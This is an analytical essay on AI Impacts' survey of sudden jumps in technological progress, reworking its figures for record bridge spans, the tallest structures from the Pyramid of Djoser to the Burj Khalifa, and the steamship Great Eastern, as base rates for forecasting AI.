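# Record Structures, Ships and Bridges in AI Impacts' Survey of Technological Jumps

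## How did AI Impacts measure a jump, and what did it find for bridges?

AI Impacts is a small research group that studies how AI matching human abilities would affect the world. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Between 2015 and 2020 the group searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, in which some measure of progress, such as the height of the tallest building or the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, rose far above its earlier trend. Katja Grace, who co-founded the group and leads its research, wrote up the survey with Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, who are now past contributors.

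Researchers disagree about whether AI will reach human-level ability gradually or in a sudden jump. This matters because a jump would be more likely to surprise people and to shift power abruptly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020), the survey's main page, proposes counting how often other technologies jumped, using that frequency as a first guess for AI, and then adjusting it for what people know about AI in particular.

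AI Impacts counts a new record as a discontinuity if it arrives at least ten years earlier than the previous trend implied. It measures the size of the jump in years, so a 50-year jump is progress that would have taken another 50 years at the old rate. It calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of 100 years or more large. It calls a discontinuity robust if one of its researchers looked at the past trend and judged the new record to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of it.

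AI Impacts looked at 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. The discontinuities were concentrated in 20 of the trends, and the other 18 had none. One event can push up several measures at once, so the 88 discontinuities came from only 63 events. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust. Three of the ten were feats of construction: the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship Great Eastern and the George Washington Bridge in New York. The others were the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, a German long-range gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor. Such jumps made up only about 1.4% of new data points in an average trend, but about 14% of its total progress.

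The data are rough, and AI Impacts expects them to contain many small errors. But Grace (2020) writes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that it would be surprising if correcting them added or removed more than three of the ten events.

### Turning a record into a number of years

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, friends and a bounty on their website. Some were inventions, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and others were whole trends, such as building heights. They then needed a quantity to measure. For the cotton gin, this could be pounds of cotton per worker per day, the cost of ginning or the number of injured workers, and the choice depended largely on which had usable data. They had not started or not finished investigating around fifty of the suggestions when they described this procedure in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress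 investigation*.

For each new record in a series of dated records, a researcher judged by eye what the trend had been up to that point. The researcher treated the trend as linear (the same amount of progress every year) or exponential (the same percentage growth every year) unless it was very clearly something else, and did not look for a curve that fitted better. They usually treated a series as linear if it did not bend upward, and tended to treat ambiguous ones as exponential. They also chose where the trend began, because a long flat stretch may be a poor guide to a recent steep one. They generally started a new trend after two fast steps in a row, but not after a single jump.

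The rest is arithmetic. AI Impacts took the average rate of progress between the first and last points of the chosen stretch, without fitting a line through the points in between. It then worked out how many years of progress at that rate the new record represented, and subtracted the years that had really gone by:

*discontinuity = (new record − old record) ÷ past yearly rate − years since the old record*

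Because of the subtraction, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century in one step scores zero.

The George Washington Bridge, between New York City and New Jersey, shows how this works. Its main span, the longest distance between two neighbouring supports, was 3,501 feet when it opened in 1931. The earlier trend starts with the Menai Suspension Bridge in Wales, which opened in 1826 with a span of 577 feet. According to Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, the record had reached 564 metres (1,850 feet) by 1929. Korzekwa does not name the bridge, but the length and year fit the Ambassador Bridge between Detroit and Windsor, Ontario.

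The record grew by 1,273 feet in 103 years, or about 12.4 feet a year. The new bridge added 1,651 feet, about 134 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the two years that had passed since 1929 gives 132, the figure AI Impacts published.

If growth is assumed to be exponential instead, the rise from 577 to 1,850 feet in 103 years works out to about 1.1% a year. At that rate, the record would have needed a little over 56 years to go from 1,850 to 3,501 feet. Subtracting the same two years leaves a discontinuity of about 54 years, which makes the jump moderate and takes the bridge off the list of ten. AI Impacts did not publish this figure, which comes from applying the exponential version of its method to its numbers.

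The spans between 1826 and 1929 fit a straight line better than an exponential curve. By 1869 the record had already reached 1,260 feet, whereas growth at a steady percentage would have put it at about 940 feet and a straight line at about 1,110. Progress was fast at first and then slowed, the opposite of exponential growth, and AI Impacts' rule is to call a series linear if it does not bend upward. The starting point also matters: if the trend begins in 1869, the same two calculations give about 166 years on a straight line and 98 on an exponential. All four estimates are well past the ten-year mark, but two are below a hundred years.

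### The eight bridges

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* (2020) lists eight discontinuities. The group picked span because someone suggested that it had jumped, but it also preferred span to a bridge's total length because span should reflect technology more than wealth. A builder with more money can add more spans fairly easily, whereas making a single span longer takes better engineering. Total length is also hard to measure, since it is not always clear where the road stops and the bridge begins.

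| Bridge | Year | Main span (feet) | Discontinuity (years) | Survived other linear trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakzam | 1430 | 449 | 2,230 | yes |
| Menai | 1826 | 577 | 146 | no |
| Great Suspension Bridge | 1834 | 889 | 403 | yes |
| Wheeling | 1849 | 1,010 | 70 | no |
| Niagara Clifton | 1869 | 1,260 | 14 | yes |
| George Washington | 1931 | 3,501 | 132 | yes |
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 | 19 | no |
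| Akashi Kaikyō | 1998 | 6,532 | 56 | yes |

The figures come mostly from Wikipedia lists, which the researchers did not check. Where two pages gave different lengths for one bridge, they picked one arbitrarily. They were also unsure what counts as a bridge. A cable car with a span of 2,831 metres would have held the record in 2020 if it counted as one.

The last column can be misread because AI Impacts uses "robust" in two ways. On its bridge page, a discontinuity is robust if it remained when the researchers tried a few other straight lines for the past trend. Five bridges passed this test, which the group describes as a small amount of experimentation. For the list of ten events, Grace instead asked whether the new record was clearly out of line with earlier ones, and the George Washington was the only bridge that looked that way. Leaving out the Chakzam Bridge, despite its 2,230-year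 jump, seems right. Before 1826 the record rose by an average of a quarter of a foot a year, and at such a slow rate a modest gain counts as centuries of progress. The 1834 bridge came only eight years after Menai had broken with the old pace, so nobody could have said with much confidence what the trend was by then.

The Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco took the record six years after the George Washington Bridge, with a span 699 feet longer. It scores only 19 years because the trend now includes the George Washington Bridge, and a large jump raises the average rate used to measure the next one. From 577 feet in 1826 to 3,501 feet in 1931, the record grew by an average of nearly 28 feet a year, more than double the average of 12.4 feet a year calculated two years earlier. At the new rate, 699 feet is about 25 years of progress, and subtracting the six years that had passed leaves 19.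 At the old rate, the Golden Gate would have scored about 51 years.

After 1937 the record hardly moved for 45 years, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023). The faster progress of the 1930s did not continue in those decades.

### Why this bridge, and could anyone have seen it coming?

Grace is not sure why the George Washington Bridge was so long, but offers two clues. First, the crossing was unusually valuable, since the bridge was the busiest motor vehicle bridge in the world as of 2016. Second, the bridge opened without stiffening trusses, the steel frameworks along the sides that keep the roadway from moving. Most long suspension bridges of the time had them, and their spans were about 60 times as long as they were thick, while the ratio for the George Washington Bridge was about 350. Its engineer, Othmar Ammann, relied on deflection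 theory, which nobody had yet confirmed for such a bridge. According to the theory, a long deck is heavy enough to hold itself steady, so it can be much less stiff for its length than a short one.

The two clues fit together, although neither proves much. Demand explains why somebody would pay for a very long span at that spot, and the theory explains how it became affordable to build one. New York's traffic is less likely to be the only cause, because San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge had a span 699 feet longer within six years.

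The 132 years may not measure how surprised people should have been. Korzekwa separates two questions that the survey's members had treated as one: how progress went, given everything we know now, and how well a forecaster at the time would have done by extending the trend. The same calculation often answers both, but Korzekwa describes three ways in which the answers can differ.

Later data can clarify a trend that was ambiguous at the time. Steamships were getting faster before aeroplanes crossed the Atlantic, but it was hard to tell then whether their progress was linear or exponential. Ships built afterwards showed that it was linear, so in hindsight steamships would have needed about 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. A forecaster who thought the trend was exponential would have been wrong by much less. We may also know of records that nobody knew of then, or that no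 single person knew all of. Korzekwa gives bridge spans as one example, since the engineers of the Menai bridge may never have heard of Chakzam, in Tibet. Sometimes the people close to a project also have far better information than a graph provides. The second transatlantic telegraph cable was a huge advance on the first, but mostly because the first had worked so badly. In the years between, it made sense to ask when someone would get an ordinary cable to work.

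This last point applies strongly to the George Washington Bridge. A bridge of that size takes years to build, so a forecaster in 1929 could see it under construction on the Hudson and had no need to extend a trend line from 1826. The 132 years measure how far the bridge departed from the earlier trend, but they are a poor guide to how much warning people had.

Korzekwa still prefers description for now because it does not require anyone to imagine what a past forecaster would have thought, and its results are easier for other researchers to reuse and to compare across technologies. These reasons are fair, but description leaves out what a forecaster would have expected, which matters in a survey meant to help people forecast AI.

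### The next record

The Akashi Kaikyō Bridge in Japan was still the longest when AI Impacts published its list. Diario Panorama's *China comenzó la construcción del puente colgante más largo del mundo* (2026) notes that the Çanakkale bridge in Turkey now holds the record. The Turkish bridge opened in 2022 with a main span of 2,023 metres (6,637 feet), which two projects would exceed if completed.

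The Zhangjinggao bridge, under construction over the Yangtze in China, will have a main span of 2,300 metres. According to Xinhua's *张靖皋长江大桥南航道桥南锚碇主体工程完工* (2026), its builders finished the main structure of the south anchorage, the block that holds the ends of the cables, on 25 August 2026 and are now moving on to the parts above. In *Čudo infrastrukture*, Raknić (2026) expects the bridge to open before 2028.

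The other would cross the Strait of Messina between Sicily and the Italian mainland, with a planned span of about 3,300 metres. Objections from Italy's Court of Auditors set the project back eight months, according to Il Post's *Il progetto del ponte sullo Stretto è tornato indietro di otto mesi* (2025). *Ponte sullo Stretto, Ciucci a StrettoWeb* (Calabrò, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the national public works council had unanimously backed the bridge, and the head of the company in charge hoped for approval that month from CIPESS, the government committee that approves large public investments. In mid-November, both the committee and the court had yet to give their consent. The infrastructure minister, Matteo Salvini, expected work to begin in early 2027 if they did, according to *Ponte sullo Stretto, Salvini* (Cascone, 2026). The method cannot yet give Messina a score because, without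 an opening date, we don't know how many years to subtract.

By AI Impacts' method, the Zhangjinggao bridge would count as a moderate discontinuity if it opens in 2027. The record span grew by about 31 feet a year from the Menai bridge in 1826 to the Çanakkale bridge in 2022. Zhangjinggao would add 909 feet, or 29 years of progress at that rate, only five years after Çanakkale, which would put it about 24 years ahead of the trend.

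The discontinuity disappears if the Turkish bridge is left out and the Chinese span is compared with Akashi Kaikyō. The average up to 1998 was nearly 35 feet a year, and the new span is 1,014 feet longer, which also comes to 29 years of progress. But in this case 29 years will have passed, so there is no jump. The whole difference comes from the Turkish bridge, which improved the record by 105 feet after 24 years. Because the gap is now measured from 2022, the Chinese span counts as a jump rather than as the field catching up with its trend. A score of a few decades in a table like the one above therefore deserves some suspicion, although a score of 132 years that rests on a gap of only two years is much less affected by this problem.

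### Were the trends chosen because they looked jumpy?

AI Impacts acknowledges that it looked for trends likely to contain jumps. People sent in cases that they thought were sudden, and the researchers found others by searching online for pictures of abrupt graphs. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large robust discontinuity, but because of how the trends were chosen, we shouldn't expect the same rate among trends picked at random. AI Impacts says that it never set out to estimate the frequency in arbitrary trends, and that its rates can serve as a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar ones. The bound is loose because the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside it.

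Nuño Sempere, whom AI Impacts credits with an independent study of ship sizes, tried to get closer to a random sample. Sempere took fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably did not have jumps in mind. He read about each one and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. Nineteen seemed to have a discontinuity, thirteen might have had one and eighteen probably did not. Twelve of the jumps looked big, which is 24% of the sample. Sempere guessed that about a third of those twelve would prove large and robust if somebody collected proper data, which would leave four in fifty, or 8%.

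The guess of a third has a little support. AI Impacts had studied eight of the fifty technologies and found large, robust discontinuities in three. Sempere had marked nearly all eight as plausible big jumps. But eight cases is very few. Sempere also worked by impression, without a ten-year or hundred-year threshold, and suspected that someone interested in jumps would see too many of them.

The two percentages also measure slightly different things. Sempere counted whole technologies, some as broad as robotics, while AI Impacts counted single measures such as bridge span. A broad technology has dozens of possible measures and looks discontinuous if any one of them jumps. If 8% is about right for technologies, the figure for one measure chosen at random is probably lower, and well below 32%.

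## How far ahead of the trend were the Pyramid of Djoser and later record structures?

People have built tall structures for much longer than they have built long bridges, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* traces height back about twelve thousand years. It tracks four records because "tallest" can mean several things.

One height record is for the tallest structure ever built on land, including radio masts held up by cables. Another covers only freestanding structures, which excludes those masts. Neither record can decrease, because a tower that has burned down or collapsed still counts. A third is for the tallest freestanding structure still standing at the time, so it decreases if the holder loses its spire and nothing else matches its previous height. The last is for buildings, which must have floors that people regularly use, and it doesn't count rooftop antennas.

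Almost all the heights come from Wikipedia lists. AI Impacts fixed some inconsistencies and filled some gaps from other websites, but did not check the lists thoroughly. It treated early growth in each series as exponential and later growth as one or more straight lines. The table gives the jumps in years ahead of the trend. A dash means the structure was less than ten years ahead or did not compete for that record.

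| Structure | Year | Height (m) | Tallest ever | Tallest ever, freestanding | Tallest standing | Tallest building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | 62.5 | ~9,000 | ~9,000 | ~9,000 | – |
| Meidum Pyramid | 2610 BC | 91.65 | ~1,000 | ~1,000 | ~1,000 | – |
| Beauvais Cathedral | 1569 | 153 | – | – | 138 | – |
| St Nikolai, Hamburg | 1874 | 147.3 | – | – | 224 | – |
| Rouen Cathedral | 1876 | 151 | – | – | 307 | – |
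| Washington Monument | 1884 | 169.3 | 106 | 106 | – | – |
| Eiffel Tower | 1889 | 300 | ~10,000 | ~10,000 | 54 | – |
| Singer Building | 1908 | 187 | – | – | – | 383 |
| Metropolitan Life Tower | 1909 | 213 | – | – | – | 320 |
| Empire State Building | 1931 | 381 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| KVLY-TV mast | 1963 | 628.8 | 20 | – | – | – |
| Taipei 101 | 2004 | 509 | – | – | – | 13 |
| Burj Khalifa | 2009 | 830 | – | 32 | 35 | 90 |

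Most of the very large scores, including the Chakzam Bridge's, come from records that had hardly changed for centuries. The Pyramid of Djoser is a better example of a jump than most because it was nearly five times as tall as the previous record.

### Reworking the figure for Djoser

According to Grace, the tallest structures took 7,000 years to go from 5 metres to 13. That is growth of about 0.014% a year, or a doubling roughly every 5,000 years. If growth had continued at that percentage, the time needed to go from 13 metres to 62.5 would have been (with ln for the natural logarithm):

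*7,000 × ln(62.5 ÷ 13) ÷ ln(13 ÷ 5) ≈ 11,500 years*

The 13-metre record belonged to the Anu ziggurat, a temple platform built at Uruk in present-day Iraq in about 4000 BC. Subtracting the roughly 1,350 years between it and the Pyramid of Djoser leaves a jump of just over 10,000 years. The published figure is about 9,000. If the rise from 5 to 13 metres took 6,000 years instead of 7,000, the same calculation gives about 8,500, which is closer. A straight line would make the jump about 42,000 years, so the exponential curve gives the more cautious estimate, as it did for the George Washington Bridge.

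Grace has a doubt about the 13 metres. The ziggurat was a flat structure with a temple on top, and the temple looks about as tall again, so the whole thing may have stood about 26 metres high. A height of 26 metres would shrink the jump in two ways, since Djoser's builders would have had less to add and the earlier growth would have been faster. The time needed falls from 11,500 years to about 3,700, which leaves about 2,400 after subtracting the 1,350 that had passed. Grace did not expect the correction to stop Djoser from being a big discontinuity, and it doesn't. (Neither Grace nor AI Impacts published these sums, which are rough and apply the survey's method to Grace's heights and dates.)

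The trend before Djoser also rests on three records spread over thousands of years, and taller buildings may have vanished. AI Impacts accepts that its early records are presumably incomplete, but thinks the large early jumps are unlikely to depend much on which ones are missing. This seems right for Djoser, since someone would have to find a lost building about 60 metres tall from just before the pyramid to bring the jump below a hundred years.

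### How the pyramid came about

Before Djoser, the usual Egyptian tomb was a mastaba, a flat rectangular block of mud brick above an underground burial. *The Step Pyramid of Djoser at Saqqara* (Mark, 2016) puts the tallest mastaba at about 6 metres. Djoser's chief minister, Imhotep, seems to have begun with a mastaba too, but with an unusual square base.

The French architect Jean-Philippe Lauer, who spent about fifty years excavating and restoring the site, worked out the stages of construction. The first tomb was about 8 metres high. The builders widened it twice without making it taller, then enclosed it in a four-step pyramid about 42 metres high, and finally enlarged that to six steps. Egyptologists disagree about why they enlarged the tomb. The first tomb was lower than the wall around it, and Lauer thought the builders wanted people to see it from the capital, Memphis. Others, including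 Mark, suspect from the square plan that Imhotep intended to build a pyramid from the start.

Imhotep's most important change was to build in stone. The Institute of Egyptian Art and Archaeology's *Saqqara* describes the pyramid as the world's first known monumental stone structure. Its builders laid the blocks in courses that leaned inward, which helped keep the heavy mass from breaking apart. Much of the design around the pyramid was old. According to The Past's *Monumental Legacy* (2026), Imhotep modelled the enclosure wall on the mud-brick precincts of an earlier king, Khasekhemwy, but used dressed limestone throughout.

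Stone on this scale also took far more labour than mud brick, which suggests that the crown had gained a new degree of control over workers and materials. Some of the stone came from the wide trench around the complex, which served as a "huge quarry" for the pyramid, according to a survey reported in Live Science's *Step Pyramid of Djoser*.

It is less certain how the workers raised the stone. Most accounts involve ramps. *On the possible use of hydraulic force to assist with building* (Landreau, Piton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that water power helped to lift it. The paper argues that a huge nearby enclosure has the features of a dam for trapping sediment and water, and that water could have flowed through part of the trench. If this is right, a new lifting method would help to explain the jump. But the argument depends on interpreting the terrain and the surviving structures. Even without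 a water lift, a king who could command the labour and a material that could bear the weight mostly explain why the pyramid was so much taller than a mastaba.

### One leap, or the start of a faster trend?

Smarthistory's *Step Pyramid complex at Saqqara* calls Djoser's complex the "big bang" of Egyptian pyramid building. Over the next century, four more pyramids set the height record in turn, ending with the Great Pyramid of Giza at 146.5 metres. The record more than doubled in those hundred or so years, while a doubling before Djoser had taken around 5,000 years.

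Grace treats this change of pace as the more basic event and the jump at Djoser as its start. The later pyramids fit that reading, but the first step was still abrupt. At the average pace between Djoser and Giza, growth from 13 metres to 62.5 would have taken about 180 years. If Egyptians had spent those years building ever taller tombs, the graph would show a sharp bend and no jump. But the tombs before Djoser's were lower than the ziggurat, and the only known intermediate heights are the stages of his pyramid.

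The Meidum Pyramid, about 40 years later, was 29 metres taller than Djoser's. This put it about 1,000 years ahead of the trend, based on the average growth since AI Impacts' first record, which was still extremely slow. If the trend starts with the ziggurat instead, the same method gives about 290 years. Grace does not count this jump as robust, because it is unclear what anyone should have expected after Djoser, and the size of the jump depends almost entirely on that expectation. An observer who had concluded that kings would now build much bigger tombs every generation might have seen no jump at all.

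The Bent Pyramid came next and added another 13 metres, but it was only 12 years ahead of the trend. By then there had been two fast steps in a row, so the trend used for comparison was new and much steeper. AI Impacts leaves those 12 years out of its results because sources differ by about five years on the pyramid's date.

Growth then stopped, and by Grace's account the Great Pyramid remained the tallest structure until Lincoln Cathedral in England surpassed it in 1311. Ghosh, in *These are the world's tallest structures throughout history*, gives the record to Old St Paul's Cathedral in London from 1221. Historians dispute the height of both spires, but on either account the Great Pyramid kept its record for nearly 4,000 years. Extrapolating the pyramid builders' percentage growth for one more century would have given a height of about 340 metres, which no structure reached until the Empire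 State Building.

The Pyramid of Djoser marked the start of faster progress, but that progress lasted only about a century. The growing need for stone could have ended it. A solid pyramid needs about eight times as much stone to stand twice as high, so each new record took a much larger share of what the kingdom could produce. The run also depended on very few people. Ghosh credits one pharaoh, Sneferu, with the vision behind three of the five record pyramids, so the run could also have ended because a later king wanted something else.

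### What the choice of record does to the Eiffel Tower

The Eiffel Tower is about 10,000 years ahead of the trend if the records of destroyed structures still count, and 54 years ahead if they don't. In both series it took the record from the Washington Monument, which was 130.7 metres shorter and five years older, so the two figures differ only because the series have different past rates of progress.

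The record for the tallest structure ever built had risen from 5 metres to 169.3 metres in almost 12,000 years, or about 1.4 centimetres a year. At that rate, an increase of 130.7 metres would take about 9,450 years, which AI Impacts rounds up to 10,000.

The height of the tallest structure still standing fell after a storm brought down Lincoln's spire in 1548 and other churches later lost theirs to collapse or lightning. The Great Pyramid had also lost about 10 metres from its top, so by 1647 the tallest structure left was Strasbourg Cathedral, at 142 metres. Builders regained the lost height quickly in the late nineteenth century, and the record rose from 147.3 metres at St Nikolai in 1874 to 169.3 metres at the Washington Monument in 1884, or 2.2 metres a year. At this rate, the Eiffel Tower represents about 59 years of progress. It was finished five years after the Washington Monument,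 which puts it about 54 years ahead of the trend.

The tower's lead over the trend also depends on the starting date. AI Impacts begins this last stretch of the trend in 1874. If it had begun in 1647 with Strasbourg, the average increase would have been about 11.5 centimetres a year and the tower would have been about 1,130 years ahead of the trend.

Neither record is a very good measure of what engineers could do. The all-time record shows no progress between 1311 and 1884, although builders in the 1870s were clearly getting more ambitious. In the record for standing structures, builders get credit for reaching heights that medieval masons had already passed. Rouen Cathedral counts as a 307-year jump for beating St Nikolai by 3.7 metres, even though it was 9 metres shorter than Lincoln Cathedral had once been.

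Grace classes the Eiffel Tower as a robust discontinuity only among structures still standing. It was 54 years ahead of the trend there, which counts as moderate, so it is not one of the ten large and robust events. This seems sensible, since a record that rose only 9 metres in almost six centuries gives little idea of what to expect next. The same problem applies to Djoser's pyramid, where the earlier trend was even flatter. The best reason for treating the two differently is that Djoser's pyramid was 4.8 times as tall as the previous record, compared with 1.8 times for the Eiffel Tower, so its lead is much harder to attribute to a poorly known trend.

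Skyscrapers repeated the pattern of the pyramids on a smaller scale. The record for buildings rose by less than 30 metres between 1221 and 1889. The Singer Building in New York then added 19 metres in 1908, which put it 383 years ahead of the trend, and the Metropolitan Life Tower was 320 years ahead a year later. The researchers started a new trend after those two buildings. The Empire State Building beat the Chrysler Building by 62 metres, a far bigger gain than either of the earlier two, but it was only 10 years ahead of the trend for buildings and 19 years ahead in the other series.

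As a building, the Burj Khalifa in Dubai is 90 years ahead of the trend. It broke the record of Taipei 101, which was 319 metres shorter and only five years older. Among freestanding structures, the previous record holder was the CN Tower in Toronto, which is 553 metres tall and was finished in 1975. It does not count as a building because most of it has no floors. For freestanding structures, the method therefore subtracts 34 years instead of five, and the lead falls to just over 30 years. If masts count too, the previous record was 646 metres, set by a Polish radio mast in 1974, and the same method puts the Burj Khalifa almost exactly on trend. Grace counts it as a robust discontinuity only in the series for buildings, where it is a moderate one.

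## Why is the Great Eastern 400 years ahead on one curve and 11 on another?

The Great Eastern was an iron passenger steamship, 692 feet long and 82 feet wide, that entered the Thames in January 1858. It had sails, paddle wheels and a propeller, and room for 4,000 passengers. Its displacement, or weight when fully loaded, was 32,160 tons, about five and a half times that of the largest British warship then afloat. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was already famous for railways, bridges and tunnels, and had designed two earlier record-breaking steamships, the Great Western and the Great Britain.

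### Why Brunel wanted such a large ship

As far as Grace can tell, the Great Eastern existed because Brunel thought it would be good. The decision does seem to have been largely Brunel's, but there was an argument about coal behind it.

Steamers bound for Australia had to refuel on the way, and coaling stations were few east of the Cape of Good Hope, according to Shipping Wonders of the World. In 1851 Brunel became consulting engineer to an Australian steamship company and recommended 5,000-ton ships that would stop for coal only once. The Victorian Web, a site on nineteenth-century Britain, reports that the company did not take up the idea at the time. A year later Brunel took a much bigger proposal to the directors of another firm, the Eastern Steam Navigation Company. EBSCO's *Brunel's SS Great Eastern* describes a ship that could sail from London to Australia without stopping.

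Brunel had used the same reasoning for the Great Western in the 1830s. Most engineers then believed a steamer could not carry enough coal to cross the Atlantic and still have room for passengers. Ocean Liners Magazine's *The Man Who Invented the Ocean Liner* (2018) gives Brunel's answer that a ship's capacity grows with the cube of its dimensions, while water resistance grows only with the square. A ship twice as long, wide and deep holds eight times as much but needs only about four times the power at the same speed. If the same share of the hull holds coal, the larger ship can go twice as far.

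The Great Eastern was 1.77 times as long as the liner RMS Persia, which was the world's largest ship when it appeared two or three years earlier. Enlarging the Persia by that factor in every dimension would multiply its capacity by about 5.6, its resistance by 3.1 and its range by 1.77.

The destination helps to explain why Brunel increased the size so much in one step. A ship with coal for three-quarters of the voyage would still have had to stop, so intermediate sizes offered less. But he didn't have to build so large, since the one-stop ships of 1851 would have been useful and much smaller.

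### A civilian ship measured against warships

AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's first-rate ships of the line, the big warships that fought in a line and exchanged broadsides. Size was an advantage in such battles because a larger ship carried more guns and was harder to sink. The figures run from 1637 to 1876 and come from a table made by Wikipedia contributors, which AI Impacts only spot-checked.

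Grace argues that data on warships can stand in for data on all ships. The largest ship in the world must always have been at least as large as the largest British warship. Just before the Great Eastern, the two records were nearly equal, because the Persia was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships. If the overall record started level with the naval one or above it, and both ended at about the same size, the overall record can't have grown much faster on average. The Great Eastern must therefore have been at least roughly as far ahead of ships in general as it was ahead of warships. The argument would fail if a much larger ship had appeared in the two or three years after the Persia, but AI Impacts knows of none.

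The Great Britain measured 3,443 tons at its launch in 1843, about 11% more than the largest warship of the day. The Persia's dimensions give roughly 4,070 tons, about 8% more than the largest warship launched before it. Civilian and naval records seem to have stayed close for at least a decade, so the substitution looks sound.

These tons are units of capacity, which shipbuilders worked out by an English rule known as builder's old measurement, or BOM. Naval Marine Archive's *Summary of yacht measurement rules up to 1933* gives the version of 1773, with lengths in feet:

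*tonnage = (length − 0.6 × breadth) × breadth × (breadth ÷ 2) ÷ 94*

The deduction of three-fifths of the breadth allows for the slope of the bow, as the Irish Statute Book's *Registry of Ships Act 1787* explains. Half the breadth stands in for the depth, which the earlier rule of 1694 had required people to measure. For the Great Eastern the sum is:

*(692 − 49.2) × 82 × 41 ÷ 94 ≈ 22,990 tons*

This is a crude estimate, and it suits steamships badly because they were longer for their width than sailing ships and engines and boilers filled much of their hulls. AI Impacts used it because the long series was in those units. Displacement avoids the problem and gives almost the same result, putting the ship 407 years ahead of the exponential trend, compared with 416 by tonnage. Sources differ on the ship's displacement, though, and EBSCO's figure of 22,500 tons would reduce the 407 years to about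 320.

### Where 416 and 11 come from

HMS Duke of Wellington, which measured 3,759 tons in 1852, held the record before the Great Eastern. The Great Eastern was 6.1 times as large. As with the bridges, the number of years this jump represents depends on where the trend begins.

AI Impacts describes the tonnage series as linear until 1804 and exponential afterwards. Between 1804 and 1852 the record grew by about 0.8% a year, which would put the Great Eastern about 213 years ahead. Starting in 1701 lowers the growth rate to less than 0.5% a year and raises the jump to about 390 years. This is much closer to the published 416 years, so the researchers seem to have averaged growth over most of the series. Even the fast growth between 1839 and 1852, about 1.5% a year, leaves a jump of 117 years, so the ship is a large discontinuity on all of these exponential trends. AI Impacts did not publish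 the figures of 213, 390 and 117 years, which come from applying its method to its table of warships.

But the warship record's growth rate increased over time, from about 0.3% a year between 1701 and 1804 to 0.6% between 1804 and 1839 and 1.5% between 1839 and 1852. Measured against an exponential trend, the warships alone produce eleven jumps of ten years or more, which suggests that an exponential curve fits them badly.

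A hyperbola fits better. It speeds up so much that it reaches infinity at a finite date. In the version that AI Impacts tried, the quantity that changes at a steady rate is one divided by the cube of the tonnage:

*1 ÷ tonnage³ = c × year + d*

Here *c* and *d* are constants, and *c* is negative. As ships grow, the left side falls in a roughly straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, which would correspond to an infinitely large ship. On this curve, no warship was ten or more years ahead of its time. The Great Eastern was 11 years ahead by tonnage and 13 years ahead on the matching curve for displacement.

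The 11 years run from the Great Eastern's launch in 1858 to 1869, when the curve reaches its size. The ship was 6.1 times as large as the Duke of Wellington, so its value of 1 ÷ tonnage³ is 229 times smaller, and the curve reaches that value only a few weeks before it reaches infinity. A ship ten times larger still would have added only those few weeks to the lead. The 11 years are therefore close to the maximum possible for a ship launched in 1858, and they indicate very little about how unusual the Great Eastern was.

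The two curves imply nearly the same thing about 1858 itself. If both pass through the records of 1701 and 1852, the exponential gives about 3,860 tons for the largest warship of 1858 and the hyperbola about 4,190. The Great Eastern was more than five times as large as either. The curves differ enormously only in what they imply about later years: ships growing along the exponential need centuries to reach 22,990 tons, while ships growing along this hyperbola get there by 1874. (That date is a few years later than AI Impacts' own because the line passes through different points.)

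### Which curve could a forecaster have defended?

By 1857 the hyperbola had a good record. Someone in 1804 could have drawn both curves through the warship records of 1701 and 1804 and extended them. Those projections, calculated here from the AI Impacts table, compare with the later ships as follows.

| Year | Warship | Exponential (tons) | Hyperbola (tons) | Actual (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
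| 1839 | Queen | 2,800 | 3,160 | 3,104 |
| 1852 | Duke of Wellington | 2,900 | 3,640 | 3,759 |
| 1859 | Victoria | 2,960 | 4,080 | 4,116 |

The hyperbola is never wrong by much more than 3%, while the exponential falls short by 10% and eventually by 28%. This comparison is biased toward the hyperbola, because AI Impacts chose the cube after seeing the whole series, and nobody in 1804 had a reason to choose it. AI Impacts also does not know why ship sizes would follow such a curve. Still, a forecaster in 1857 could see that growth was accelerating, and had good reason to expect the next warship to be bigger than an exponential trend implied.

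The same forecaster had no grounds for following the hyperbola all the way to 1869, because no shipyard can build an infinitely large ship. Some limit had to stop the growth before then, but the forecaster could not have told from the series when. The largest warship in the data measured 8,946 tons, well under half the size of the Great Eastern. Grace has the impression that not much happened for a while after that, and wonders whether the forces behind the trend had pushed shipbuilders to build larger until they hit some constraint.

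The Great Eastern's career suggests that the slow growth of docks, harbours and canals may have kept much larger ships from being practical. In 1862 the ship struck a rock near New York, which tore a hole 83 feet long in the outer hull, and no dry dock in the world could take it. The repairs cost $350,000 and kept the ship in America for months. When the Suez Canal opened in 1869, it was too shallow for the Great Eastern.

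The hyperbola was useful for predicting the next few years, but not for predicting when growth would have to slow. The Great Eastern's 11-year score depends on the part of the curve that failed, so it is not a good reason to remove the ship from the list of ten.

As with the George Washington Bridge, people at the time had better information than any curve could give them. The builders laid the keel in May 1854, and in June 1856 Scientific American's *The Great Eastern Steamship* described the huge ship under construction in London.

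### How long the other ships took

On the exponential trend, ships would have taken about four centuries to match the Great Eastern, but they took about four decades. The Oceanic passed it in length in 1899, the Celtic in gross tonnage (a later measure of internal volume) in 1901, and the Imperator in passenger capacity in 1913. To get from the Persia's size to the Great Eastern's by 1901, ships had to grow by nearly 4% a year, about nine times the rate that the 416-year figure implies. The exponential trend therefore underestimated later growth, while the hyperbola overestimated it.

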